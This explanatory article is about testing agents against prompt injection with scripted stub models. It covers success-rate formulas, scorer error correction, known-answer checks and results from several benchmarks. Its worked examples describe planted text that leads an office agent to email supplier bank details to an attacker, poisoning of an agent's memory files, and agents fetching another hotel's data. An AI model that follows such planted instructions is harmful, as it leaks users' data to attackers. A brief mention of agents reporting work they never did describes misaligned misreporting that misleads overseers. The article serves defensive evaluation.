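# Prompt injection tests with stub models: what the results establish and what they say about real models

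## What a prompt injection test consists of and what a stub replaces

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker plants text in material the software will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared file, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that can call tools, such as email or a database, to carry out a task. Planted text that would make a chatbot give a bad answer can make an agent send a file to a stranger or delete a record.

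Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, describe an agent's work as a loop. In its simplest form, the model selects an action, the surrounding software executes it, and the result returns to the model as text before the next choice. The returned text is the weak point because, as Shaw (2026) explains in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, the user's request and the contents of a retrieved document reach the model as one stream, and nothing in the design marks which parts are instructions. The US standards institute, NIST, calls this kind of prompt injection "agent hijacking" in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded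 against every model.

A prompt injection test stages the attack where it can do no harm. The test harness is the software that sets up the test, delivers the attack, runs the agent, and scores and reports the outcome. Developers often try out a harness with a stub, a scripted stand-in that returns prepared answers, before they connect a real model.

Suppose a company has an office assistant that can read files, look up supplier records and send email. An employee asks it to read a supplier's onboarding document and list the forms that are still missing. An attacker has added a passage to the document with instructions to email the bank details of all the company's suppliers to an outside address. Shaw uses a similar example, in which the planted text is in a hidden comment that a human reader would never see.

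### Stubs, mocks and fakes

Meszaros (2007), in *Test Double Patterns*, calls any stand-in used in software testing a "test double", after the stunt double in a film, who needs to resemble the actor only as closely as the scene requires. A stub feeds prepared values into the software under test. A mock is given a list of expected calls and fails the test if the real calls differ. A test spy records the calls it receives so that the tester can inspect them later. A fake does the actual job in a simplified way, as when a small in-memory database replaces a full one. Meszaros recalls a project whose tests ran 50 times faster after such a swap.

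Few people keep to these definitions. Meszaros noted that people often use "mock" to mean a stub and sometimes a fake, and writers on prompt injection use the terms no more strictly. For example, the "mock tools" in *NetInjectBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that manage computer networks, are spies in Meszaros's terms because they record each call and its arguments.

Testers use doubles when the real component is slow, unavailable or has unwanted side effects. They also use them for control, because a stub can force software down a path it would otherwise seldom take. This control is especially important in security work. When Shaw ran 43 attacks on a leading model with no defence in place, one succeeded. A safeguard placed behind that model would have had almost nothing to stop, so the test would have shown very little about the safeguard. A stub that follows injected instructions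 every time gives the safeguard an attack to stop in every trial.

Meszaros warns that software running with a double is configured differently from the software customers will use, so at least one test should run without the double. He also warns that beginners often replace part of what they meant to test. The company can use a stub to test whether the office assistant's email safeguard works, because the model only supplies inputs to the safeguard. Using a stub to test whether the model resists planted text would be the beginners' mistake, since the model is what the company wants to test.

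### From test case to report

A run begins with a test case. For the office assistant, this contains the employee's request, the files and records the assistant can access, the planted passage and its place in the document, and a rule for deciding whether the attack succeeded. NIST also pairs a legitimate user task with a malicious one and treats the pair as the basic unit of testing. *AgentDojo* (2024), which NIST used for its experiments, has 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, set in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. A suite also needs cases without an attack, since an assistant that refused every request would otherwise look perfectly secure. Shaw's main suite has 52 such cases and 43 attacks. At this stage testers replace the company's data and its users. They use invented supplier records so that no real account number can leak, and the user is typically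 a fixed line of text. When the user has to reply during the conversation, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends having a second language model play the user, which is more realistic but adds cost and variation that a script avoids.

Delivery comes next, meaning that the planted text reaches the model during the trial. After the harness writes the passage into a document, the model receives it only if the assistant opens that document and the file-reading tool returns the relevant part. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo as having marked slots for attack text in places where untrusted material would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. Shaw's harness will not start if the stated location does not exist, or if the user's task would never lead the agent to read it. A tester can replace the file reader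 with a stub that instantly returns the same prepared document every time. The real file reader then goes untested, so the trial would not reveal whether the production version cuts off long documents just above the planted passage.

Testers gain the most from replacing the model itself, because real models are billed by use, take time to answer and may respond differently to the same input. *Unit testing*, from the documentation of the agent-building toolkit LangChain, recommends scripted models because they make tests "fast, free, and repeatable". Pydantic's *Testing*, written for another such toolkit, gives similar reasons and describes a switch that blocks accidental calls to real models.

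The script can be as short as a tool call followed by a final answer. A never-obeying stub for the office assistant would open the document and return the list of missing forms. An always-obeying stub would open the document, look up the bank details, request a tool call to email them to the attacker's address, and then return the same list. Neither stub interprets the document. Pydantic's simplest stub calls every available tool with preset arguments and does not use the prompt, so it would behave the same way if the document were blank. A more careful stub searches its input and responds to what it finds, so its behaviour depends on whether the injection reaches it. A simulated model obeys an injection with a probability set by an assumed formula.

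A model, whether real or scripted, outputs a proposed action, which consists of a tool's name and the arguments for the call. It might propose using the email tool to send a message full of account numbers to an outside address. Before the surrounding software carries out the action, an external control permits or blocks it by fixed rules, regardless of why the model proposed it. The company might allow its assistant to email only addresses in the staff directory, and one of the controls that Shaw tests uses an approved list of that kind. Testers can replace the control with a stub that permits everything, which gives them a baseline, or one that blocks everything, which shows whether the harness distinguishes a blocked email from one the model never proposed. Shaw's harness logs blocked calls to preserve that distinction. To find out whether its own control works, a company has to test with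 the real one in place.

If the control lets the email through, the email tool runs. A stand-in is needed here because a real tool would send real bank details to whoever owns the address. NetInjectBench uses no live network for the same reason. Shaw's tools are also harmless imitations, but the database behind them is a working in-memory engine (a fake, in Meszaros's sense), so a destructive command visibly destroys data. *INFUSE* (2026), another collection of injection tests, sends stolen data to dead-end addresses, so it can't establish whether the data would get out of a real company. That depends on the company's limits on outgoing traffic.

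The scorer then decides whether the attack succeeded, based on what the agent said or what it did. Anthropic separates the transcript, the full record of a trial, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. An agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. For the office assistant, a sound rule counts the attack as successful if an executed email sent account numbers to the attacker's address. A rule that checked only whether the email tool had run would also count a legitimate email, such as one an employee asked the assistant to send to a colleague with the list of forms. AgentDojo's scorer applies fixed checks to the end state. Other harnesses use a language model as the judge, and INFUSE reports one success rate that relies on such judges and another that does not. Testers can also replace the judging model with a stub that returns a prepared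 verdict, to check whether that verdict reaches the report unchanged.

Finally, the harness calculates the attack success rate, which is the share of attack trials that the scorer counts as successful. If the office assistant goes through 40 trials with planted text and sends out the bank details in 10 of them, the rate is 25%. Trials without an attack are not counted. Shahriar and colleagues found that the field has no other universally comparable measure, so comparisons rely heavily on this one, even though a single rate can combine very different harms. NIST averaged the rate over five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient to stealing and deleting a user's files and then demanding a ransom. The average was 57%. It rose to 80% when NIST tried each attack 25 times, because a model's output varies and an attacker who can keep trying is more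 likely to get through. If a stub follows a fixed script, repetition doesn't change the rate. The script and the software around it determine the result, because an attack succeeds only if the planted text reaches the stub, the script makes the stub follow it, and the controls allow the action, all in the same trial.

### Two meanings of "validated"

Antivirus companies had a related problem in the early 1990s. Customers wanted to check that their scanners worked, but nobody could responsibly send them live viruses. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with real viruses to setting fire to the office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. Researchers produced a harmless 68-character file, the EICAR test file, named after the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research. It contains no virus code and prints a line identifying itself when run, but scanners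 flag it because their makers agreed that they should.

AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), guidance from an industry body for testing standards, says that flagging the test file shows only that a scanner is installed and "awake". The scanner may still be badly configured, and it may not detect any real viruses. A scanner that does not flag the file has not failed either, since no rule requires a product to recognise it. AMTSO issued the guidance because people had begun to use the file for jobs it could not do, including comparing products using altered copies. The agreed definition covers one exact sequence of characters, so ignoring an altered copy is not an error.

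An always-obeying stub is like the EICAR file in that people decided the response beforehand. An EICAR test uses a dummy attack on a real scanner, so a flagged file shows that at least some part of the scanner works. A stub run may use a genuine attack, but the stub replaces the model whose weakness the attack exploits, so the run doesn't test any part of the model.

When developers call a harness "validated", they may mean that it works as designed: the planted text arrives, blocked actions stay blocked, and the verdict matches what happened. Known-answer checks, which are runs whose correct verdict the tester knows beforehand, can supply evidence of this, and stubs suit them well. Developers may instead mean that the harness predicts how a model behaves, so that a low attack success rate in the test goes with a low rate in use. A harness has to work as designed before it can predict behavior,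 but working as designed doesn't ensure that it will. When NIST published its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026, it was still asking the public how to define "validation" and "verification" for AI.

In Shaw's subtitle, "a validated harness", "validated" means only that every test case is "measurement-valid". The planted text must reach the agent, the user's task must be possible, and the rule for success must count the attacker's action but no legitimate one. Meeting these conditions does not establish how a given model would respond to the case, so Shaw refuses to treat a low attack success rate under fixed attacks as proof that a model is robust. Simulated models alone do not establish how a real model would respond either. After comparing its simulations with a real model, *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) downgraded them to "hypothesis generators".

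Suppose the company's developers run 40 attack trials with a stub that always obeys the planted text. The stub proposes the email in every trial, the control blocks it each time, and the report gives an attack success rate of 0%. The developers could write that the planted text reached the model, that the scorer works, that the control stops email to unknown addresses, or that the office assistant is safe from prompt injection. Which of those statements would still be true if a real model replaced the stub?

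## What follows logically from a test with a stub model

The test supports only the statement about the control, and only in a narrow form. If the log shows 40 blocked emails, the control stopped those 40 emails and would stop identical ones from a real model. The 0% doesn't show that the planted text reached the stub, because a stub that ignores its input proposes the email either way. Nor does it show that the scorer works, because a broken scorer that never reports a success would also produce 0%. Whether the office assistant is safe may depend on how often a real model would follow the planted text, and the test didn't use a real model.

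### Three factors behind one rate

Let d be the share of trials in which the planted text reaches the model. Let o be the chance that the model proposes the attacker's action once it has read the text, and x the chance that the surrounding software executes a proposed action. The true success rate, p, is then

p = d × o × x

The formula assumes that the planted text causes the harmful action, so it doesn't cover an assistant that emails the bank details to a stranger by mistake. The three events don't have to be independent, because o counts only trials with delivery and x counts only trials with a proposal.

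Suppose the company runs 2,000 attack trials. The file reader cuts off the planted passage in one trial out of ten, so d is 0.9. In half of the trials the attacker controls a mailbox on the company's approved list, so the control lets half of the proposed emails through and x is 0.5. The developers run the trials with a stub that always obeys planted text and then with two real models, one that rarely follows it (o = 0.01) and one that usually does (o = 0.80).

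| | Always-obeying stub | Cautious model | Compliant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Planted text reaches the model | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Model proposes the email | 1,800 | 18 | 1,440 |
| Software sends the email | 900 | 9 | 720 |
| True success rate | 45% | 0.45% | 36% |

The stub's 45% is consistent with both the compliant model and the cautious one, even though the compliant model is 80 times as easy to hijack. Two million stub runs would narrow the confidence interval around 45%, but o would still be the number the developers wrote into the script.

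Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, says that the evidence in a test result depends on the ratio of its probability if the model is unsafe to its probability if the model is safe. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign succeeds equally often against both, the ratio is 1 and the result is no evidence, however high the success rate. Kaur was writing about tests on real models, but the same reasoning applies to a stub run. Its result is the same whichever model the company later connects, so the ratio is always 1 and the result is no evidence about that model.

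Tests with real models have the opposite limitation. When o is close to zero, they give almost no information about x. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a suite of office tasks in which no attack on a small model succeeded in any condition, even with no defence. In one trace, the model read the planted text in a calendar entry, ignored it and answered the user's question. Those tasks couldn't distinguish a good defence from a useless one, so the comparison had to rely on banking and Slack tasks, where 19% and 58% of undefended attacks succeeded.

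Researchers who log each stage can report the factors separately. In one of Shaw's runs, a small open model reached the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and followed it in none, so d was about 0.95 and o was zero. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, tested whether a plausible user request would lead an agent working for one hotel to fetch data from another hotel that its login also covered. Agents tried in 26 of 41 trials. The server checked only that the login covered the hotel, and it answered all 26 requests, so x was 1 and the leak rate was 63%. Nothing leaked in the other 15 trials only because the agents did not try to fetch the data.

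When an attack takes several steps, the formula works only if o is the chance that the model gets as far as proposing the harmful action itself. An agent may start following the attacker's instructions and then abandon them or fail. *ANGLER* (2026), a set of tests for agents that browse the web, found that agents engaged with planted pop-ups in 52.4% of trials but completed the attacker's task in only 17.1%.

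### Correcting for the scorer

The harness reports what the scorer counted, which may differ from what happened. Let s be the share of real successes that the scorer detects and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The observed rate, q, is

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this relation for tests that try to talk models out of their safety rules. Solving it for the true rate gives

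p = (q − f) / (s − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the correction when a language model does the scoring.

Suppose the company's scorer detects 90% of real successes and raises a false alarm on 5% of failures. The stub's measured success rate would then be 43% instead of 45%, and the compliant model's would stay at about 36%. The cautious model's would rise from 0.45% to 5.4%, twelve times the true rate, because nearly all of its reported successes would be false alarms. Developers who checked the scorer only on the stub would think its errors were harmless.

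The correction recovers 0.45% if the developers know s and f. They could estimate both with stubs, by scoring scripted successes and scripted failures, but a real model's failures may not look like the scripted ones. If the false alarm rate on the cautious model's output were 4% and the developers used the stub's 5%, the corrected rate would be −0.7%, which is impossible. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the resulting error grows as s − f shrinks, since the formula divides any mismatch by that difference. When Fiedler reused one model's error rates for another on a set of biology questions, the corrected comparison ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence.

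### How the model affects delivery and scoring

So far only o has varied. With a real agent, d and f may vary too, because the model chooses what to read, which tools to use and how to word its answer.

A stub for the office assistant opens the onboarding document because its script contains that step. A real model might answer from the file's title, stop after the first page, or open three related files as well. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested agents that operate a computer. In early experiments, GPT-4o often failed to find the web page containing the planted text, which they point out isn't the same as resisting the attack. They therefore added a setting in which each trial starts with the agent already at the planted text, so that d is 1 by design. In their tests one agent attempted the attacker's task in 92.5% of trials, but no agent's success rate in that setting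 exceeded 66.2%. They attribute much of the gap between attempts and successes to lack of skill. A more capable model could thus raise both d and o without being any more likely to attempt the attacker's task after reading the planted text.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, studied a case in which delivery depends almost entirely on the model. They attacked OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps files about its owner and its own rules and loads them at the start of each session. The attacker first has to get the agent to write false material into those files, and the harm comes in a later session. When the attack targeted the files describing the agent's identity and rules, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted the false material in 65.4% of trials and GPT-5.4 in 96.2%.

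Wang and colleagues also planted the material themselves to measure the later stage alone. The product of their two stage rates should roughly equal the rate for the whole attack, and for two of the four models it is within three percentage points. The gap is larger for Claude Opus 4.6 (40% calculated, 33% measured) and GPT-5.4 (73% calculated, 63% measured). Chance may explain part of these gaps. Forced delivery may also contribute, because it includes trials that the model would have stopped at the first stage, and the model may behave differently in those. A factor measured under forced delivery is therefore not necessarily the o in the formula.

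A scorer's false alarms depend on the model because models that don't carry out an attack respond in different ways. A stub that never obeys returns a plain list of missing forms. A real model might return the list with a warning that quotes the planted instruction, and a scorer that searches for the attacker's address would count that response as a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example of two systems that are each compromised in half of the trials, and a scorer that is right 80% of the time on both. The scorer reports 60% for one system and 46% for the other because the mix of false alarms and missed attacks differs between them.

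### Three claims that a stub run might support

Developers may cite a stub run to support any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that a path is open if a model obeys the injected instruction, that no model can trigger a certain action, or that their model is compromised at a certain rate.

One successful run is enough to show that a path is open. If the always-obeying stub proposes the email and the software sends it, then the software would not stop a model that made the same proposal from leaking the bank details. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly distinguish red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as an "existence proof" from red teaming as measurement. The run proves this only for the parts that were real. If the file reader was a stub too, for instance, the run doesn't show whether the planted text could reach the model at all.

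To show that no model can get an action executed, the developers have to rule out every proposal a model could make, and 40 blocked emails are only 40 proposals. A single email that gets through in a stub test refutes the claim, but to establish it the developers have to reason from the control's rule. If the rule permits email only to listed addresses, and the software offers no other way to send email, then nothing the model writes can get a message to an unlisted address. Stub runs help check that the code follows the rule. Baig and colleagues reason this way when they remove the hotel's identity from the inputs a model can supply. Their security argument has to hold even if the attacker completely controls the model. They reject testing the model as a substitute, since passing any number of trials "bounds a rate and not a possibility".

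A claim about how often a particular model is compromised requires o, so stub runs can't support it. Running the real model behind a strong control doesn't supply o either. Baig and colleagues recorded no leaks in 108 trials with blatant injections in the set-ups where the interface or an added instruction guarded against them. They don't attribute this result to the models, because when the interface refuses the request, the data can't leak whatever the model does. They measured the models' resistance only in the set-up where obeying the injection could succeed, and 46 of 132 trials there leaked data.

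### When the stub's result is an upper bound

Under the right conditions an always-obeying stub puts a ceiling on the success rate of every model, including models that don't exist yet. Since o can't be greater than 1, no model can exceed d × x, as long as d and x are no higher for the model than they were for the stub. The developers therefore have to establish three things for each test case:

- Every action that could achieve the attacker's aim passes through the control.
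- The script covers the worst action, meaning that the control is at least as likely to allow the scripted action as any other that would achieve the aim.
- The planted text reaches a real model no more often than it reached the stub.

If all three hold, a stub result of 0% is very strong, because the company no longer needs to know o. A result of 45% is much less useful, because it is consistent with both the cautious model and the compliant one. The ceiling applies to the true rate, so a scorer with false alarms could still report a few successes even when the control is perfect.

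Each condition can fail in an ordinary way. Suppose the stub opens one document and the planted text reaches it in half of the trials. With x at 0.5, the stub's rate is 25%. A real model that also opens the supplier's other files might encounter the text in 90% of trials and follow it in 80% of those. With the same x, its rate would be 36%, which is above the supposed ceiling of 25%. Or suppose the script always uses an unlisted address. The control then blocks every attempt, so the developers don't learn what would happen if the planted text named an approved address.

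Baig and colleagues ran into a failure of this kind. After they removed the hotel's identity from the tool's inputs, the tool never accepted a call that named another hotel, so a stub scripted to make that call would have had a 0% success rate. Real agents, however, got the other hotel's data in 12 of 56 trials (21%) by a route outside the tool, which the obvious script didn't include. The test set-up had left this route open, and the researchers say their production system closes it.

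### Transfer as an argument with premises

Moving from a stub to a real model is an inference, and it can be written out like any other. For the office assistant it might run as follows:

1. In the harness, the control blocked every email to an unlisted address.
2. The control's decision depends only on the tool's name and the arguments of the call.
3. The production system uses the same control with the same settings.
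4. The assistant has no way to send email that avoids the control.
5. Therefore the assistant will not email bank details to an unlisted address, whichever model runs it.

This argument has no premise about how often a model obeys. Concluding that "the assistant is rarely compromised" would require assuming that the real model obeys about as often as the stub, and the stub run provides no evidence for that.

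People who build computer simulations have long distinguished these two kinds of support. In *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, Sargent (2015) defines verification as checking that the program correctly implements the intended model, and validation as showing that the model is accurate enough for its intended use across the conditions it is meant to cover. A simulation may be valid for one question but not another, so Sargent asks for a separate judgement on each, against a margin of error that the developers set at the start. High confidence usually requires comparing the simulation's output with data from the real system under several sets of conditions.

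An always-obeying stub is a crude simulation of a model. Developers verify the stub by checking that it proposes the right email at the right moment, but its validity depends on what they use it for. If they want to predict the success rate to within ten percentage points, the stub's 45% is close enough for the compliant model, at 36%, but far too high for the cautious model, at 0.45%. They could learn this only by running the real models.

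*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) covers a related problem in causal inference, namely when researchers may apply the result of an experiment in one population to another. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that the literature mostly lists threats to doing this and seldom states the assumptions that would justify it. In their method, the researcher draws a diagram of the causes at work and marks each mechanism that might differ between the two populations. An unmarked mechanism is assumed to be the same in both. If every mechanism is marked, nothing carries over and researchers have to start from scratch in the new population.

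In one of their examples, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and New York's population is older. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, researchers can take the effects from Los Angeles and weight them by New York's ages. Stub results can carry over in a similar way. Replacing the stub with a real model certainly changes the mechanism that produces proposals, and it may change reading and scoring. It leaves the control alone if the control sees only the proposed call. The chance that the software executes a given action therefore transfers, but the mix of proposed actions has to come from the real model:

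p = the sum, over all harmful actions a, of (share of trials in which the real model reads the text and proposes a) × (chance that the software executes a)

The mix can matter a lot. For example, a model might follow planted text only when the address belongs to a supplier on the approved list. If it reads the text in 90% of trials and obeys in half of those, and the control allows all its emails, the true rate is 45%. If the developers multiplied the real model's d and o by the stub's x of 0.5, they would get 22.5%, half the true figure.

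These assumptions are just as strong when left unstated. Kaur shows that a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless something links the two settings, because the inputs that cause failures could be very rare in the test and very common afterwards. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) accepts that such a link may be defensible for a narrow, well-defined workflow. It recommends that regulators require explicit limits on the tasks, tools and model versions a claim covers, with evidence connecting the tests to those limits.

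### Could a stub tuned to real data predict o?

The script doesn't have to be so crude. The company could run a real model a few thousand times, record how often it follows planted text of different kinds, and build a stub that follows each kind at the same rate. It could then use the stub to try out fifty versions of its control without paying for fifty rounds of model calls.

The knowledge of o would still come from the runs with the real model. The tuned stub extends that knowledge to new cases, and the results of Baig and colleagues suggest caution about how far it can be extended. An older GPT model obeyed an injected command in all 18 trials when the command posed as an official directive in the user's message, and in none of 18 when it sat in data that a tool returned. A stub tuned on the directives would have predicted 100% obedience for the commands in tool data. Three newer GPT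 models obeyed neither kind in 30 trials, so a stub tuned on the older model would have been wrong about its successors too. *ANGLER* reports a similar split for a more recent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which engaged with content planted in web pages in at most 5.4% of trials, while direct prompt injection succeeded against it in 32.5%.

To trust a tuned stub's prediction, the company would need runs with the same model version, instructions and tools it plans to use. The formula would have to include whatever affects how likely the model is to obey, such as the source of the text and the user's task. The developers would then have to predict the results for attacks they had not used in the tuning, run the real model on those attacks, and check whether the error stayed within a margin they had set beforehand.

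Even a stub that passed would need checking again later. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss the same difficulty in medicine, where researchers sometimes use an easily measured quantity, such as cholesterol, to predict an outcome such as heart disease. Once the quantity becomes an accepted predictor, drug makers try to change it directly, and researchers have to reassess what a drug does for the disease in the changed population. Similarly, a company would have to recheck its stub if it retrained its assistant to resist the attacks used to tune the stub, or if attackers moved on to other attacks.

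## Checking the harness with cases whose answer is known

When the company's stub run returned 0%, the developers couldn't tell whether the control worked or the scorer was broken. They can find out by running cases whose correct verdict they already know, since any other verdict means the harness or the case has a fault. Most of these runs need no real model, so developers can repeat them after every code change.

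### Attacks that must count, and runs that must not

The always-obeying stub must score as an attack success. The developers first replace the email control with a stub that permits everything, because the real control would block the email and the attack would correctly score as a failure. The office assistant's stub then emails the bank details to the attacker's address, and the report should show a 100% attack success rate. A lower figure points to a fault somewhere between the stub's proposal and the report. For example, the email tool may have rejected the arguments, or the scorer may still use the old name of a renamed tool.

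Crashes inside a scorer are easy to miss without test cases whose answer is known. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 test cases in which planted text is meant to corrupt the task the agent is already doing, such as by inflating a refund. Its scorer counts a check that crashes as false, so a crash while checking for the attack could look like a failed attack. Running a case in which the attack should succeed would expose the error.

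The stub should also finish the user's task. In *SkillLifeBench*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on tasks with reusable tools that were out of date or altered. In 103 of 840 runs, the agent completed the task and also achieved the attacker's goal. A scorer that took a completed task as a sign of safety would miss all 103. The benchmark also counts an attack as successful even if the agent later repairs the damage, which suggests scripting another stub that sends the email and then deletes it from the sent folder.

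A stub tests the scorer only on the routes in its script. If the stub always puts the account numbers in the body of an email, a scorer that never checks attachments will pass.

The scorer must not count the never-obeying stub as an attack success. This check catches scorers that raise false alarms, but the plain stub is too easy a case because it never touches the email tool. Harder versions might email the list to a colleague, or warn the user about the planted passage and quote the attacker's address. Near misses are useful too. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests, distinguishes an agent that never called the attacker's tool from one that called it with the wrong arguments, and counts neither as a success. A stub can act out either case. *SkillLifeBench* ran 560 controls of this general kind, including safe completions,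 refusals, partial results and harmful actions, and all of them passed.

The correction formula requires the false alarm rate on a real model's output, and people have to read real transcripts to estimate it. For *Beyond Instruction Override*, people reviewed 89 runs by four models and agreed with 173 of the 178 automatic verdicts on the task and the attack.

### Doing nothing and doing the task properly

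The harness must record that an agent that does nothing was never hijacked but also failed the user's task. Real models can come close to this result. In *SkillLifeBench*, GPT-6-Luna never achieved the attacker's goal on the 60 tasks with altered or outdated tools, but it completed only 19 of them.

The developers should therefore run one stub that stops immediately and another that reports success without doing the work. The second might output "no forms are missing" without opening the onboarding document. If it passes, the scorer may be faulty, or the document may really have no missing forms. If the document has none, the developers should change it so that the stub's answer is wrong.

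A reference solution, meaning a script that does the user's task correctly, must pass. If it fails, the task may be impossible or the scorer too strict. Running it again with the email control in place shows whether the control blocks legitimate work. A single reference solution can't show whether the scorer accepts other correct solutions, so the developers need a few variants, such as the same list of forms in a different order.

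Evaluation frameworks often include fake models that can fill these roles. Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, has a mock model that returns whatever outputs the tester supplies, including tool calls. garak, NVIDIA's scanner for weaknesses in language models, has a test model that always returns an empty string and another that repeats the prompt. The repeating model outputs the attacker's words without obeying them, so it exposes scorers that only search for those words. PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, can write its prompts as text instead of sending them to a model, so testers can read what a model would have received.

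### Whether the text arrives and the verdict is still open

To check that planted text reaches the agent, developers can replace it with a harmless marker, run the user's task as usual, and look for the marker in what the agent received. *Beyond Instruction Override* used such runs to confirm that planted text would reach the agent in a tool result during ordinary work. If the office assistant's file reader cut off the document before the planted passage, the marker would be missing.

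A harmless marker can reach the model in cases where an attack would not. A filter that removes suspicious passages would leave the marker in place, and an agent that takes a different route through the files may never open the document. The harness can also look for the marker in the wrong place. *METAPI* reports no successful attacks against CaMeL, a defence in which one model writes a program from the user's request alone and another interprets the tool results. But many of those runs never reached the planted text, and the code connecting CaMeL to the tests could pass along the original data instead of the altered version. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that the harness's record of delivery doesn't prove that the model received the text. Checking the model's input for the marker is safer.

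The attack's success condition must also be false before the agent starts. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates attacks on OpenClaw and similar personal agents, rejects cases where the condition is already true. The paper gives the example of an attack meant to delete a file. If the file is already missing, the scorer will report a success even when the agent ignores the attack.

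Some faulty conditions start false and become true through ordinary work. For example, a rule that counts any sent email is met as soon as the office assistant sends a colleague the list of forms. *METAPI* catches this by running each task without the attack, under the same defence, and excluding any attack whose condition that run already meets. A single run may not be enough for a real model. If the model meets the condition by chance in one ordinary run out of 20, a single run will miss the problem 95% of the time.

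*METAPI* generated 183 attacks, but its evaluator could score only 156 of them when no defence was in place. The others may have been excluded for reasons such as failed delivery, a condition that was already met, or a technical error. Leaving undelivered attacks out of the success rate shows what happens once the text arrives, while including them shows how the whole system performs, which depends partly on which files the agent happens to open. *METAPI* reports both kinds of rate.

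### How much these checks catch

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, measured the value of such checks by breaking scorers on purpose. The October 2026 study used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and updates a shop's or airline's database. τ-bench scores a run by carrying out the reference solution and comparing the resulting database with the one the agent left. It also checks the agent's replies for required text. The runs contained no attacks, but the faults could occur in any harness that scores attacks by the final state of a database.

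Chen's suite has three known-answer controls. An agent that does nothing, or only says the right words, must fail. The reference solution must pass, and so must an accepted alternative spelling of a required answer. The suite also has five invariants, which are rules that must hold whatever the correct verdict is:

- Scoring a run must not change the database.
- Scoring the same run twice must give the same verdict and leave the same state.
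- The order in which the harness scores runs must not affect the verdicts.
- If the scorer crashes partway, it must restore the database and report the error.
- After a session ends, the database must stay as the agent left it, with no extra actions on record.

Chen then planted defects one at a time, using 21 variants from seven classes. Each variant went into scorers for the shop, the airline and a small artificial domain, which made 63 combinations. In six of them, Chen's probes didn't distinguish the broken scorer from the original, so the main result covers the other 57.

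| Planted defect | Combinations | Check needed to catch every detected variant |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the database and never restores it | 9 | Agent that does nothing |
| Restores the database only if scoring succeeds | 9 | Crash partway |
| Fails to restore the record of actions | 9 | No single check |
| Gives verdicts that depend on scoring order | 9 | Scoring order |
| Passes every run | 9 | Agent that does nothing |
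| Ignores the database | 7 | Agent that does nothing |
| Rejects acceptable variations in wording | 5 | Alternative spelling |

The suite caught the fault in 54 of the 57 combinations and raised no false alarm on the correct scorer. The agent that does nothing was the most valuable check because it alone caught the fault in 15 combinations. The reference solution was never the only check to catch a fault, although a different set of faults could easily change that.

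All three misses involved the same variant, a scorer that hides its own crash. The crash check provokes an error and tests how the scorer handles it. When the scorer hid the error, the check recorded "not applicable" instead of a fault. Developers should therefore treat a check that unexpectedly doesn't apply as a possible failure. The 95% detection rate covers only defects that Chen thought of and planted, so it doesn't predict how many unknown faults the suite would find.

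The study found one fault that nobody had planted. τ-bench's scorer resets the database to carry out the reference solution and doesn't restore the agent's version afterward. This caused no problem in τ-bench's own software, which doesn't read the database again after scoring. But Chen's harness scored each run a second time after the session had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself, and an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check.

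Chen corrected the results by replaying the recorded tool calls on a clean database. Over 4,320 runs, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The drop ranged from 24 to 34 percentage points across agents, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went from first place to third. Chen also checked the replay against known answers, and it reproduced the original verdicts of all 137 runs that had never passed through the faulty code. In a prompt injection test, the same fault could hide successful attacks, because resetting the database would erase the attacker's changes before the scorer checked for them.

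Chen could not apply the method to a second agent framework because it produces the reference end state only inside its own run. Chen could not rebuild that state from outside and so had no case that was certain to deserve a pass. The study therefore gives no detection rate for that framework. Developers who want to audit a harness this way need access to its correct end states as well as its logs.

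### Keeping only the attacks that worked

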